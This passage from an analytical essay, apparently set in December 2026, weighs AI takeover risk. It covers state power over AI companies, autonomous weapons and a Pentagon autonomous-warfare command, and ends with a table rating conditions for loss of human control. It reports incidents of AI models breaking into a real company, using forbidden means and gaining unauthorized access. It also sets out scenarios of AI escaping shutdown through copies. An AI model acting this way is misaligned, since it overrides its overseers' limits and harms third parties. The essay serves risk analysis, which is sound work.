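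The companies went to court or answered the subpoenas, and nobody seriously expected them to do anything else. So in December 2026, a state clearly has more power than an AI company on its territory. But a state can control a company without controlling the company's systems, and a subpoena can only produce what the company knows. If the FTC had asked Anthropic in the spring of 2026 whether any of its models had broken into a real company, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, because it had not yet found the January incident.

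The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The summer's incidents suggest that this ability is incomplete, and that a company with enough influence over a model to worry a customer may still be unable to stop the model from attacking strangers.

State power over the companies also does not necessarily make AI safer. In the Pentagon dispute, the government used its power against a company that had asked for limits on automated weapons and surveillance.

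### Armies that need fewer people

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Binder thinks governments answer to their citizens partly because they need soldiers and taxpayers. Under full automation, machines could build the weapons, and armies would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. In an economy that doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, so a small country could become far stronger than a populous one.

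Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a build-up, even if they developed the most advanced AI later than others. If they had that advantage, the first rulers who no longer needed soldiers would be those whose citizens already had the least say in government.

Armies in 2026 still depend on many people to choose targets, move equipment and maintain it. But the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* describes a plan for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command will probably speed up the purchase of weapons that could remove people from decisions, though creating it does not remove them by itself.

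War also creates pressure to let weapons act alone. One of Lee's readers pointed to Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the link is cut.

Another reader thought that keeping a person in charge would be only a small handicap. If 1,000 robots fight 1,000 robots plus a man called Fred, Fred's side loses little as long as he gives only broad orders, such as to wipe out the army on the hill. This is the autopilot view applied to war, and it may be right about the battle. Keeping Fred in charge would preserve human control of the robots, but it would also leave everyone else at his mercy, because the robots could not refuse his orders. With 1,000 human soldiers, he would have to worry about what they would agree to do.

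International rules could require more people than Fred. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If both plans keep to schedule, the Pentagon's new command will have operated for about a year by the time the text is ready.

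### Which conditions hold in December 2026

None of the five conditions is fully met. The conclusion about unwanted aims depends heavily on Anthropic's finding that its models had no goals beyond their tasks. METR is independently investigating the same incidents, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff, and could confirm or overturn that finding.

| Condition | Verdict | What would change it |
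|---|---|---|
| AI pursues aims its owners reject | Partly met: models use forbidden means to reach goals that people set | Met if a model pursued a goal nobody had given it across unrelated tasks. Unmet if models kept within limits in tests they could not tell from real work |
| AI gains resources without permission | Partly met: models have gained access, but not lasting control of money or computers | Met if a system paid for its own computers for months with money it had taken. Unmet if the best models repeatedly failed against networks with alert defenders |
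| AI becomes self-sufficient | Unmet | Robots running and repairing a chip factory, its suppliers and its power supply for months without people. A fall from tens of millions to thousands in the number of people AI needs would be an earlier warning |
| People cannot switch AI off | Unmet for systems whose location people know | A shutdown that failed because copies kept running elsewhere |
| People will not switch AI off | Partly met: some users already say they would give up a great deal to keep it | Met if a government kept a system it knew to be disobedient because it could not manage without it. Unmet if banks, hospitals and ministries regularly practised working without AI |
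| Those who command force no longer need other people | Unmet | A government fighting a war or crushing mass protests with machines under a handful of commanders |
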